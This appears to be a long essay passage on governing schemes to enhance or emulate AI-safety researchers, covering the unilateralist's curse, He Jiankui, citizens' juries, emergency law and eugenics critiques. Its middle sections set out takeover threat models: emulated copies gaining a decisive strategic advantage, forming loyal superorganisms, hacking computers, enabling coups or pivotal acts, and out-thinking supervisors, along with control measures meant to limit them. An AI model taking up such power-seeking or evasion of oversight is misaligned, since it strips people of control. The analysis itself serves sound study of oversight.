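Many political philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is very demanding if taken literally, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, depending on what people decide. The principle can't mean that eight billion people should vote on each candidate for a gene therapy. It is more persuasive applied to the four permissions separately. The volunteer bears the risk of the procedure, so the volunteer's consent should carry great weight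 in that decision. The case for a worldwide say is strongest for deciding what an aligned superintelligence should do, because that decision affects everyone.

### Why the most optimistic group goes first

If nobody has clear authority, each group able to go ahead will decide for itself. The previous section mentioned the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken group out of many is enough to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also explains which group that will be.

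Suppose five laboratories could each begin enhancing researchers, and the true value of doing so is −1, where anything above zero is good for the world. The laboratories all want to do good, but they estimate the value at −2.2, −1.6, −1.0, −0.5 and +0.3. The average estimate is correct. Four laboratories decide against it, but the fifth goes ahead because it overestimated the value the most.

This is what usually happens in the model, and the example isn't an unlucky one. Let each laboratory's error come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a single laboratory wrongly sees a positive value is then about 16%. With *N* laboratories, the chance that at least one does is

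1 − 0.84^*N*

The highest of five estimates will be about +0.16 on average, just enough to go ahead. A majority vote among the laboratories would prevent most of these mistakes, since several would have to be wrong at once.

| Laboratories | Chance of a harmful go-ahead if each decides alone | Chance if they hold a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

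These figures assume independent errors. If the laboratories' errors were correlated, one wild outlier would be less likely, but voting would also help less.

The curse also works in reverse when several bodies each have a veto. If the scheme were worth +1 and all five laboratories had to agree, there would be a 58% chance that at least one wrongly blocked it. It is therefore better for each body to answer a different question. For example, a regulator can reject a dangerous gene therapy without overruling parliament's judgement about who should go first.

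Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, starting with sharing information. A group that can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of their model, the best policy for four groups is to go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Groups can also defer to the law, but national laws may only shift the problem from groups to countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. Parrish's trip to Colombia shows how easily one person can exploit such differences.

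Holding a vote requires deciding who should take part. If only groups able to carry out emulation could vote, the vote would exclude people who had stopped working on it because they thought it was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this would bias the result towards going ahead. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result, and for including the people the decision would affect.

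Deferring to the majority can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, emphasises this concession. This is a serious point about dissent, which powerful institutions often suppress, but a much weaker defence of altering people's brains in secret. Ellsberg gave the public information with which to judge its government, while a secret enhancement programme would withhold such information.

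### He Jiankui

The best-known case of a scientist going first without authority is He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. He wanted to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV. Neither twin had exactly that mutation, and doctors already had safer ways to stop the fathers' HIV from reaching the children.

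None of the four permissions was sound. The technique could make unintended changes that the children might pass on. The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. According to a Chinese court, He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged the ethics approval. Official guidelines had barred this use of edited embryos since 2003, although they carried no criminal penalties. In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan.

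Several scientists in the United States had known about He Jiankui's plan. Some objected to him directly, but none stopped it or made it public. In 2021, the World Health Organization's expert committee recommended a confidential way to report suspected illegal or unethical gene editing. Researchers who learned of a secret enhancement project would need something similar, particularly if the people running it were friends whose motives they trusted.

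He had also written his own ethical principles for embryo editing, with colleagues. A journal published them in November 2018, the month he announced the twins' birth, and retracted them in early 2019 because the group had not disclosed his relevant work. The principles emphasised mercy for families in need. Someone could easily write equally attractive principles for saving the world from AI.

China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime, but the case didn't end interest in the idea. In NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely says that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things has worked badly in health care, and that it is even more sinister when the things that might break are babies. Adults can consent, so enhancing a willing researcher would be less objectionable than what He Jiankui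 did. But the researcher can't consent on behalf of the other people whom their later work might affect.

### Asking citizens

In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people spend several days hearing evidence, questioning specialists and reaching a conclusion. In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions met for four days near Cambridge to consider embryo editing. The organisers asked them whether there were any circumstances in which the British government should consider changing the law to allow the practice for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen voted yes and four no.

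The jurors answered a narrow question about disease, not enhancement, and they didn't approve any treatment. They were invited because they had an unusually direct interest in the answer, so a jury from the general public might have voted differently.

Australia held a broader jury in 2021. About two dozen people with no professional stake in gene editing spent four days in Canberra considering when it might be acceptable. They were open to some uses under strict regulation. In 2020, researchers writing in *Science* had proposed a global assembly of at least 100 people on the same subject.

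These events show that people without scientific training can discuss a difficult technology sensibly and attach conditions to their support, but not what they would say about enhancing AI safety researchers. A jury on that subject would need to hear from people who think AI risk is exaggerated, people who want to stop AI development, and people who think nobody should enhance a healthy brain. Otherwise the organisers could get almost any result by choosing the witnesses.

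Even a well-run jury has no legal authority of its own, so what a government promises beforehand matters. Ireland's parliament had promised to respond to the recommendations of the 2016–17 citizens' assembly, which had 99 members and a chair. The assembly proposed liberalising abortion law. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and 66% of voters backed the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum.

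### When there is no time to ask

Supporters of a researchers-first scheme could object that catastrophe might arrive before any of this was finished, but Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop first, which would leave plenty of time for consultation. On the If Anyone Builds It page about making humans smarter, they write that enhancement is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032.

A delay matters more if enhanced researchers would finish their work close to when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period, and the researchers would finish somewhere in the middle. Six months of consultation makes a difference only if the AI arrives between the original finish date and the delayed one, which has a 2.5% chance. If the period were two years, the chance would be 25%. The emergency argument is therefore strong when a government knows the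 danger is close and has a technique that works almost at once, but nobody has such a technique for adults.

A government might still face that situation if a halt to AI development began to collapse. Laws already let governments act quickly and seek approval later. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that lapse unless both houses of parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Approved regulations still expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

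Time limits don't reliably end emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, which could last only 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament extended it six times, until November 2017, and moved some of its powers into ordinary law. In the United States, national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them. Presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. The deadlines did force politicians to defend each extension in public, which is useful but falls well short of ending the powers automatically.

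Expiry dates would offer even less protection with enhancement. A curfew ends when the regulations lapse, but edited genes stay in the brain. An emergency law would therefore need to limit how many people could receive the technique. It could also require a new vote before anyone used the group's ideas to train an AI.

It is better to seek confirmation before the emergency. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its Covid vaccine on 20 November 2020. The committee that recommended who should go first voted on 1 December, after months of preparation during the trials. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the vaccine in public on 10 December, and the agency authorised it the next day. A legislature could likewise debate a rule for enhancement now and leave only the final medical decision for later.

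Existing shortcuts wouldn't be enough. American emergency authorisation covers threats such as pandemics and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, so Congress would probably have to change the law to include enhancement for AI safety. The head of a federal department can waive parts of the Common Rule, but HHS requires a public notice explaining the waiver, unless a statute or executive order says otherwise. If a government won't publish its reasons for giving a few people a permanent advantage, it should struggle to claim that the emergency justified it.

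### Who tells the outsiders who the experts are?

An outside panel would need advice on which candidates understood alignment, and it would probably ask alignment researchers. If those researchers recommended one another, the panel would only be formally approving the field's own choice.

Courts have long had this problem with expert witnesses. In 1923 an American court rejected an early lie detector test because it had not gained general acceptance in its field. Relying on general acceptance works badly when the people in the field make their living from the method. Specialists in matching bite marks accepted one another's evidence for decades, and it helped convict people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider other questions too, including whether anyone had tested the method and how often it gave wrong results.

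Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial solution. Insiders will always know more about their own institution, but outsiders can judge how the insiders respond to questions. They compare this to buying a used car, where a buyer who knows nothing about engines has good reason to be suspicious if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. A panel could ask researchers to predict the results of unpublished experiments, let critics examine their work, and treat a refusal as a reason not to choose them. Researchers may have good reason to keep a few dangerous findings secret, but that wouldn't excuse them from the prediction test.

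The panel could also collect nominations from groups that disagree. People who expect alignment to be ordinary engineering will probably recommend different candidates from people who expect it to be too hard for today's researchers. A candidate both groups respect has better support than one with ten letters from close colleagues. Machine-learning researchers and computer security specialists outside AI safety could check particular pieces of work.

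None of these people can tell the panel whose ideas would hold for a superintelligence. The panel can still decide how many places there should be, what evidence would justify giving researchers priority, and who could stop the scheme. If the field can't produce that evidence in a form outsiders can check, its members should wait for the technique along with everyone else.

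## Limiting the power of a small enhanced or emulated group

A panel that could stop a scheme in its first year might be unable to do so in its tenth if the scheme's enhanced or emulated people had become far more capable than their supervisors. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one group to dominate the world. The size of the lead needed depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the dominant group might have to be safe from any attack.

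The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes Bostrom's view that many of the restraints on people in this position wouldn't apply to an artificial system. For example, most people won't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Governments also employ people who argue, leak secrets and refuse orders. An emulated researcher would presumably start with ordinary human caution and scruples, but copying could weaken the restraints that come from needing other people's help.

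### From first access to control

Salamon and Shulman listed four reasons digital minds could change the world quickly. An operator can copy them, run them on faster hardware, and avoid many disagreements by using copies of one person. The copies can then work on improving themselves. Salamon thought a clan of copies might take over by outcompeting everyone else economically or hacking other people's computers.

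Copying and speed multiply each other. If a project emulated ten researchers, made 100 copies of each and ran them all at 100 times human speed, the amount of thinking in one calendar year would be

10 people × 100 copies × 100 years = 100,000 person-years

A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time at AI safety organisations, 600 of them on technical research. The count probably missed many academics and people in China, but the emulated team would still be far ahead.

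| Team | Work in one calendar year, in ordinary person-years | Compared with a field of 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten living researchers | 10 | 0.9% |
| The same ten, made twice as productive | 20 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed, with a fifth of the work in real time | 4,800 | 4.4 times |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed, with no real-time work | 100,000 | 91 times |

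According to the same count, the technical field was growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would reach 100,000 people in about 27 years. The copies would share the blind spots of the ten people they were made from, so they would add much less to the field's judgement than to its output. But many ways of gaining power, such as finding flaws in other people's software, depend mostly on output.

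A shortage of hardware might prevent this for a long time. At the efficiency of the Fudan simulation, running 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed would take about 168 billion graphics processors, even if the program scaled up perfectly. Salamon worried that hardware might already be plentiful when someone worked out the software, so that the first successful emulation could become an enormous workforce almost at once. If hardware were the last obstacle instead, the number of copies would grow slowly and other people would have time to react.

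The last route, self-improvement, could turn a small lead into a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth is faster than exponential, a group that is slightly ahead increases its proportional lead, even if its rivals follow the same path. Suppose a group's capability doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader begins 12.5% ahead, but is twice as capable as the rival after 21 months and four times as capable after 23. If both had kept doubling once a year, the leader would have stayed about 19% ahead.

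Growth like this would eventually have to slow down, because someone has to build the chips and run the experiments. But a group that was briefly far ahead could use that time to take control of unclaimed resources, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns could make a temporary advantage permanent.

### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes what copies could do that separate people can't. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Most of the sacrifices would be routine. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and thinking clearly, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks under an hour. Operators could also test teaching methods on thousands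 of copies, keep the best students and delete the rest.

Emulations that feared deletion would resist these measures. Groups without that fear would be cheaper to employ, so Shulman expected them to drive out the others in an unregulated market. Within weeks or months, a country that banned these measures could fall behind one that allowed them.

The same method could produce loyalty. An operator would test one emulation exhaustively, including in staged situations, and then use billions of copies of it to staff an army, a civil service and a police force. The operator would replace these copies with fresh ones before experience could change their minds. There could be a police officer for every resident. Shulman recognised that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

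Superorganisms might also lack the caution that restrains human governments. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy with a first strike, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved files, so for its members the losses would be no worse than the deletions that happen on a normal day.

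The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that organisms and small teams often share values closely but nations don't, which suggests that sharing values gets harder as a group grows. He added that even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly, and that ordinary contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman described, particularly since an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before being copied. Hanson did accept that copies of the same highly trained worker would cooperate a bit more easily.

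Hanson also pointed out that copies working on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. This is a serious problem for research, because most of that learning is lost if the operator keeps returning to a single saved version.

An alignment project would therefore have to choose between keeping the copies loyal and letting them learn. Value drift is a change in a person's goals caused by enhancement, emulation or long isolation. Resetting the copies every week would prevent most of it, but would leave them with the same handicap as an emulation that can't form memories. If the project let them run for four years at 100 times human speed, each would experience 400 years, more than three times the longest human life on record, and nobody knows how that would affect their goals.

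The project could save a copy of each researcher on the day of the scan, and wake it now and then to ask it whether its successors still want what it wants. This might catch a researcher who had become cruel or obsessive. It would work less well for subtle changes, because someone who has thought about ethics for 200 years ought to disagree with their younger self about something, and the younger self couldn't easily tell whether the change was an improvement.

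### Taking power without many helpers

People trying to seize a government have usually needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They worry about AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that developers build into AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. An emulation project could create all of these dangers with emulated human minds.

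A small group might gain power over a government without a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI systems that companies use internally, distinguishes a deliberate seizure of power from an unintentional one. In an unintentional seizure, a government comes to rely on a company's systems for its most important operations. If an emulated team wrote a country's cyber-defences and were the only people who understood them, ministers might find it very hard to refuse the team anything.

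The operator of the hardware might also manipulate the emulated researchers. It could ask an emulation to break into a rival's computers and, if the emulation refused, restore it from a saved copy and try a different story. After 10,000 attempts the operator might find one that worked, and could then use it on every copy. Limits on the group therefore have to apply to the operator as well.

### Why modest enhancement gives no such lead

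Making ten living researchers twice as productive would add less than 1% to the work of the safety field. Each of them would have to become 10,000 times as productive to match the emulated team. Living people can't copy themselves overnight, and an improved gene therapy would need years of new trials. Embryo selection would give everyone else two decades' notice, though a comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* treats this slowness as an objection to the plan.

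Enhanced people could still be dangerous if they had ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have. One of them might find a far more efficient way to train AI and give it to a single company. Benson-Tilsen supports human enhancement, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons why it might increase the risk from AI and asks readers to suggest others. In the training example, though, the company's lead would come from the AI, so restrictions on building powerful AI would work better than restrictions on the researchers. They would also apply to everyone else.

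### Are good intentions enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reasonable to fear a power grab, but they expect that choosing altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and designing the institution well would make the risk manageable. On the If Anyone Builds It page about making humans smarter, one reason they give is that the enhanced people would only need to become clever enough to design an aligned superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. They consider this much easier than controlling an AI whose mind nobody understands.

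That comparison is persuasive, but it sets a low standard. Every dictator has had a human brain and human emotions, so these guarantee very little about how a person will use power.

Some evidence suggests that choosing altruistic people would help. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people more selfish only if being moral wasn't central to how they saw themselves. But the stakes in such studies are tiny. The researchers also measured moral identity with a questionnaire, and someone who wanted a place in an enhancement scheme would know which answers to give.

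Enhancing people slowly is a better safeguard than choosing people who seem altruistic, because others can watch what happens and stop the process. Emulation might not allow this, since a project could go from one copy to thousands as soon as it had the hardware. The argument Yudkowsky and Soares make for modestly enhanced people therefore doesn't apply to fast emulations, even though both groups would start with human motives.

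A 2025 exchange between the computer engineer Wei Dai and the AI researcher Cole Wyeth shows how difficult the problem becomes with emulations. Wyeth had suggested training an AI to imitate one person so closely that it would amount to an emulation. Dai feared that, with the resources of whole galaxies, some people might do terrible things and others might waste an enormous opportunity. Dai also thought human values were vague even on apparently simple matters, such as wanting to stay alive, so they might give no clear guidance in such unfamiliar conditions.

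Wyeth replied that regulation and careful selection of the first few batches of uploads could prevent the worst outcomes. Dai thought many people would object to choosing uploads for their skill in philosophy, because the group would have a far higher proportion of atheists than the general population. Dai also thought that the first batch, once it had power, might not upload anyone else.

Wyeth admitted that being included wasn't guaranteed, and said that an uploaded Wyeth would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch, and wouldn't try to rule alone. Although this was a casual remark in a comment thread, it supports Dai's second point, because even someone with no wish to dominate others thought first of bringing in people from the same community. If each batch chose the next, a narrow group could remain in control without anyone acting in bad faith, so someone outside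 the group should decide who joins it.

Dai thought uploading carefully chosen people might be acceptable, but found it much more frightening than a pause of several decades. Wyeth liked the idea of a long pause but doubted that governments could maintain one.

### One group acting for everyone

Some people hope that the first group to build a safe superintelligence will use it to stop all the others. This is called a pivotal act, and a common example is destroying the chips that other AI projects depend on. A commenter in the 2022 debate about pivotal acts suggested a gentler one, in which thousands of fast emulated copies of the best thinkers would act as a kind of global police force, watching AI projects and stepping in before anything went wrong.

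Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised plans of this sort in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Critch had heard dozens of people argue for them, at least a dozen of whom were serious. They argued that the first group to build a safe AGI should shut down other projects by force, because misaligned AGI could kill everyone and one of those projects would probably build an unsafe AGI if allowed to continue. Critch accepts both of these premises.

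Critch thinks this wrongly assumes that the group has to do everything itself. Well before the group had AGI, it would probably have other surprising capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but thinks AGI developers are the wrong people to plan or control them.

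Critch argues that a group would also do damage merely by intending to act by force. Other institutions would stop trusting the group, and rivals would fear for their safety and take more risks to get ahead. Inside the group, newcomers who disagreed would look like potential traitors. If the group got a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

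Copying would ease one of these problems, since a team of copies of trusted people needs few newcomers, but it would make the others worse. If a rival government learned that a thousand fast researchers were preparing to shut down its AI industry, it might attack their data centre while it still could.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same goal through many acts by many people and institutions, which takes more coordination but requires less extreme risks. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes a reply objecting that no smooth process leads from the world of 2022 to a good future, and that people who relied too heavily on a general rule such as "heroism never makes a big difference" would die if humanity were facing the exception, because the rule would give them no warning.

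The reply is right that a rule of thumb can't exclude every exception. But a group that wrongly believed it was an exception would feel just as certain as one that was right, and fast emulations could act on that belief before anyone had checked it. A commenter on Critch's post wrote that the more technical ability a group has, the less political support it needs. Enhancement and emulation would increase technical ability, so it makes sense to compensate by giving the group less authority to act and leaving any use of force to a body that other people can remove from power.

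### What each limit would cost

The most obvious limit is to expand slowly. A project could start with one copy of each of ten researchers, running at human speed, and allow its total thinking to double only after a review. If reviewers approved a doubling every six months, the team would do about 1,300 person-years of work over a four-year lead, compared with 400,000 for a team that began at full size. Doubling every month would raise the gradual team's total to nearly 300,000, but reviewers would have only 30 days to notice a problem before each expansion.

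Even monthly reviews might be enough to catch obvious faults such as confusion or memory loss, but they would be poor at catching value drift, because each step would expose the emulations to more experience than the last. The project could increase the number of copies first and the speed later, so that no single mind gained decades more experience than its supervisors.

Several independent groups could watch one another, with different researchers, separate hardware and preferably different governments, because groups that shared a funder might all give in to the same pressure. Shulman describes a stronger arrangement for two countries that distrust each other. Each would contribute emulations to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program whose source code anyone could read. Inspectors could send only short public messages, to prevent them from communicating in code, and operators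 would regularly return them to saved states so that they couldn't take secrets back to their own countries.

Creating three groups would mean paying for extra scans, and if the groups raced one another, they would use up the long lead that Salamon's plan depends on. To prevent this, they would need a shared speed limit, and each would want proof that the others were keeping to it.

Outside ownership of the hardware would provide the firmest control, because an emulation can't think without a computer. A public body could own the machines and slow or stop them. But that body would control the most productive workforce in the world, and might be tempted to use it for its own ends. One answer is to split control between an institution that runs the machines and another that holds the cryptographic keys needed to start new copies. Both would have to agree to expand the work, though either could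 stop it.

Every extra institution also gives thieves another place to attack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that insiders or outsiders could steal a company's AI system, and an emulation could be stolen the same way. The thief would be kidnapping a person and could then copy them as often as they liked. No limit on the original project would protect that person.

If the group had to publish its results, it would have a harder time building a secret lead. But publication would also help rival AI developers, and the group would inevitably learn things about how brains learn that shouldn't be public. Reviewers would also struggle to keep up. If each person-year produced one paper, the team would publish 100,000 a year, and everyone in the safety field would have to review nearly two a week. A better rule might be to publish only results that the group wanted someone to act on, in a form that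 ordinary experts could check.

The last limit is to let the group advise but leave decisions to people who haven't been enhanced or emulated. The bodies that might have this authority, discussed in the previous section, would in practice be short of time.

| Time between checks | Experienced at 100 times human speed | Experienced at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight (16 hours) | 67 days | 1.8 years |
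| One week | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| One month | 8.3 years | 83 years |
| Three months | 25 years | 250 years |

If the emulations ran a hundred times faster than humans, a board that met every three months would face advisers who had spent 25 years preparing for each meeting. The simplest remedy is to pause the emulations while the board deliberates. They wouldn't notice the pause. If the board deliberated for a month after every month of work, the project would lose half its output, which seems reasonable given the speed-up.

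Even if a board could pause the group, the group could still persuade it to make bad decisions. Advisers who are much cleverer than a board can choose which options it sees and make their favourite look like the only sensible one. The board could ask a second group of emulations, based on different people, to argue against each proposal, and could refuse anything its own experts couldn't follow. Refusing those proposals would mean losing some good ideas, and if alignment needed ideas beyond ordinary human understanding, it would block the work the scheme was for. The board could still let the group continue its research, but shouldn't let anyone build a superintelligence based on an argument that only the group understood.

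### Restraining people who have rights

Many of these limits would be plainly wrong if a government imposed them on living scientists who had committed no crime. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that making a digital mind safe is likely to involve mistreating it. They say a system deserves moral consideration if there is a real chance that it has interests. An accurate emulation of a human brain would meet that standard more easily than almost any other software.

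Emma, an imaginary emulation, illustrates the problem. A company builds her around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thoughts are so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. She needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she can think consistently, and some of that time probably resembles dreaming or psychosis. The company then tests her in virtual situations without telling her that they are tests. Making her safe involves confining her, monitoring her and changing her goals.

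Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that are easy to commit in such a process, including deception, wrongful destruction and causing suffering. They think there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone has worked out how to avoid these wrongs, though they don't claim that avoiding them is impossible.

An emulated researcher would differ from Emma in important ways. A real person would have agreed to the project, the emulation would remember agreeing, and nobody would need to build an accurate copy's goals from scratch. But many damaged copies could be made before the first accurate one. Consent also has limits. Courts, for example, won't enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery.

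Some restraints could be less harmful to volunteers with certain views about identity. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Someone who thinks the person would survive might see deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. A project could therefore look for volunteers who didn't mind resets and deletions.

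Unfortunately, Shulman expects volunteers who will accept deletion for a shared cause to be the people who form superorganisms. Choosing them makes it easier to restrain them without wronging them, but it also removes one of the main reasons a large group of copies might refuse to follow orders. A project would be safer with people who valued their individual lives, and would then have to treat them accordingly.

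The least harmful limits restrict what an emulation can do without altering its mind. Running at human speed is no hardship, since everyone else lives at that speed. Many jobs already require people to publish important results, or give them no control over weapons and factories. Secret tests are harder to justify, but the project could tell volunteers beforehand that some situations would be staged, as psychologists sometimes do. Changing an emulation's goals against its will would be much worse, and a general agreement signed before the scan could not justify it.

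Giving every copy full political rights, including a vote, would create another danger. Ten researchers could become a thousand voters in an afternoon, and a rich enough group could win elections by buying hardware. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. To prevent it, all the copies of a person could share a single vote while each kept its own protection against torture, forced labour and deletion. The copies might reasonably object after a few decades, when they had become quite different people. But it would be easier for a country to give them more political power later than to take it back.

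Emulations would also need to be able to quit. Running a thousand retired copies at human speed would take about 1% of the hardware needed to run the same number at 100 times that speed, so a project that could afford the research could also afford their retirement. It should set aside the money before the first scan and give control of it to someone who doesn't depend on the research results.

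## Weighing the charge of elitism and eugenics

Some critics would reject the proposal even if a project chose its researchers fairly and treated its emulations well. They object that a small group of intelligent people has decided the world needs more people like them, but even more intelligent. They call this eugenics, and a few people who favour enhancement also use the word.

### What the critics have written

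The best-known version of the charge comes from a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. They criticise seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. The first four are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which roughly share the hope that technology will take people far beyond their present limits. The other three are rationalism and effective altruism, the movements behind most of the proposals to enhance safety researchers, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

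In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has reprinted, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motive for building AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They think many of that tradition's prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their evidence, which includes overlapping membership, a preoccupation with IQ, and tens of billions of dollars from billionaires. Gebru and Torres name Jaan Tallinn as one of these billionaires, and his money pays for the 2026 funding round on human self-enhancement. They accept that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views.

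Gebru and Torres object mainly to AGI. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and they want engineers to build systems with defined uses. Yudkowsky and Soares also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, so the two sides agree on much of what should happen next. They disagree about what should come after that, and a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses is close to what Gebru and Torres fear.

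Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, made a similar case for general readers in *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reports that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. According to a review in the NZ Herald, Becker attacks eugenics, among other ideas, and dismisses most of the science behind these visions of the future. If he is right about the science, there is no benefit in being among the first chosen for emulation.

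The remark that links eugenics most directly to AI safety came from Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction. He said that some rationalists in Berkeley are "committed to a long-term eugenics program" to create smarter people who would then make AI safe. Zusha Elinson quoted him in an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article about Silicon Valley parents who were paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests, some of which promised to predict their embryos' IQ. Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos* reprints part of the article, including Hsu's remark. Hsu was describing other people's plans, and the excerpt doesn't name those people. His remark is good evidence that the idea circulates in Berkeley, but weak evidence that anyone is running a programme.

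Mother Jones (2026) profiled Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem of AI safety. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing human embryos. He puts the chance of AGI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20%, which would probably leave time for a generation of cleverer children to grow up. The magazine also lists investors, including Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, who have put money into both AI and genetic selection, and who by its account are therefore funding both the danger and the proposed remedy.

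### Julian Huxley's two causes

Francis Galton, a British scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. According to the historian Emily Merchant in UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics*, he believed that some classes and races were richer than others because of differences in inborn ability, and that education couldn't change this. Americans acting on such ideas sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century (Scientific American's *Donald Trump Wants to Make Eugenics Great Again. Let's Not*). Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then began murdering disabled people.

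Julian Huxley connects this history to transhumanism. He was an evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO, and he had argued against Nazi racial theory in the 1930s. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) recounts that in February 1951 he sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it transhumanism. He published an essay under that title in 1957. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Seen & Unseen. He also proposed that couples use sperm from specially selected donors. His record supports Gebru and Torres when they trace transhumanism back to a eugenicist.

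But the movement changed a great deal after Huxley, who thought about the species and had little interest in what any one person wanted to become. Dunér shows that the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s were individualists, often libertarians, who distrusted central planning and wanted people to be free to alter their own bodies. Anders Sandberg defended this as a right to "morphological freedom".

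Historians disagree about how sharply eugenics declined after the Second World War. Daniel Kevles thinks that Nazi crimes largely discredited it as a social programme, while Alison Bashford and Philippa Levine find that milder versions continued in some countries. Diane Paul argues that critics and supporters of enhancement both describe eugenics by its worst brutality, critics to condemn the new techniques and supporters to show how different they are. Both sides therefore neglect the gentler eugenicists, whose aims were much closer to those of people who want to improve humanity today.

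### Five claims in one word

"Eugenics" can mean anything from mass murder to a couple choosing between embryos, so it helps to separate the claims critics make when they use the word. Some apply much better to embryo selection than to adults who volunteer for gene editing or emulation.

| Claim | Adult volunteers | Embryo selection |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas descend from eugenics | Partly, through transhumanism | Yes |
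| It ranks people by intelligence | Yes, if a committee chooses the cleverest | Yes, before birth |
| The rich and well connected gain | Mainly the well connected | Mainly the rich, at present prices |
| It steers reproduction | No for living adults, though copying emulations comes close | Yes |
| Nobody has asked the public | Yes | Yes |

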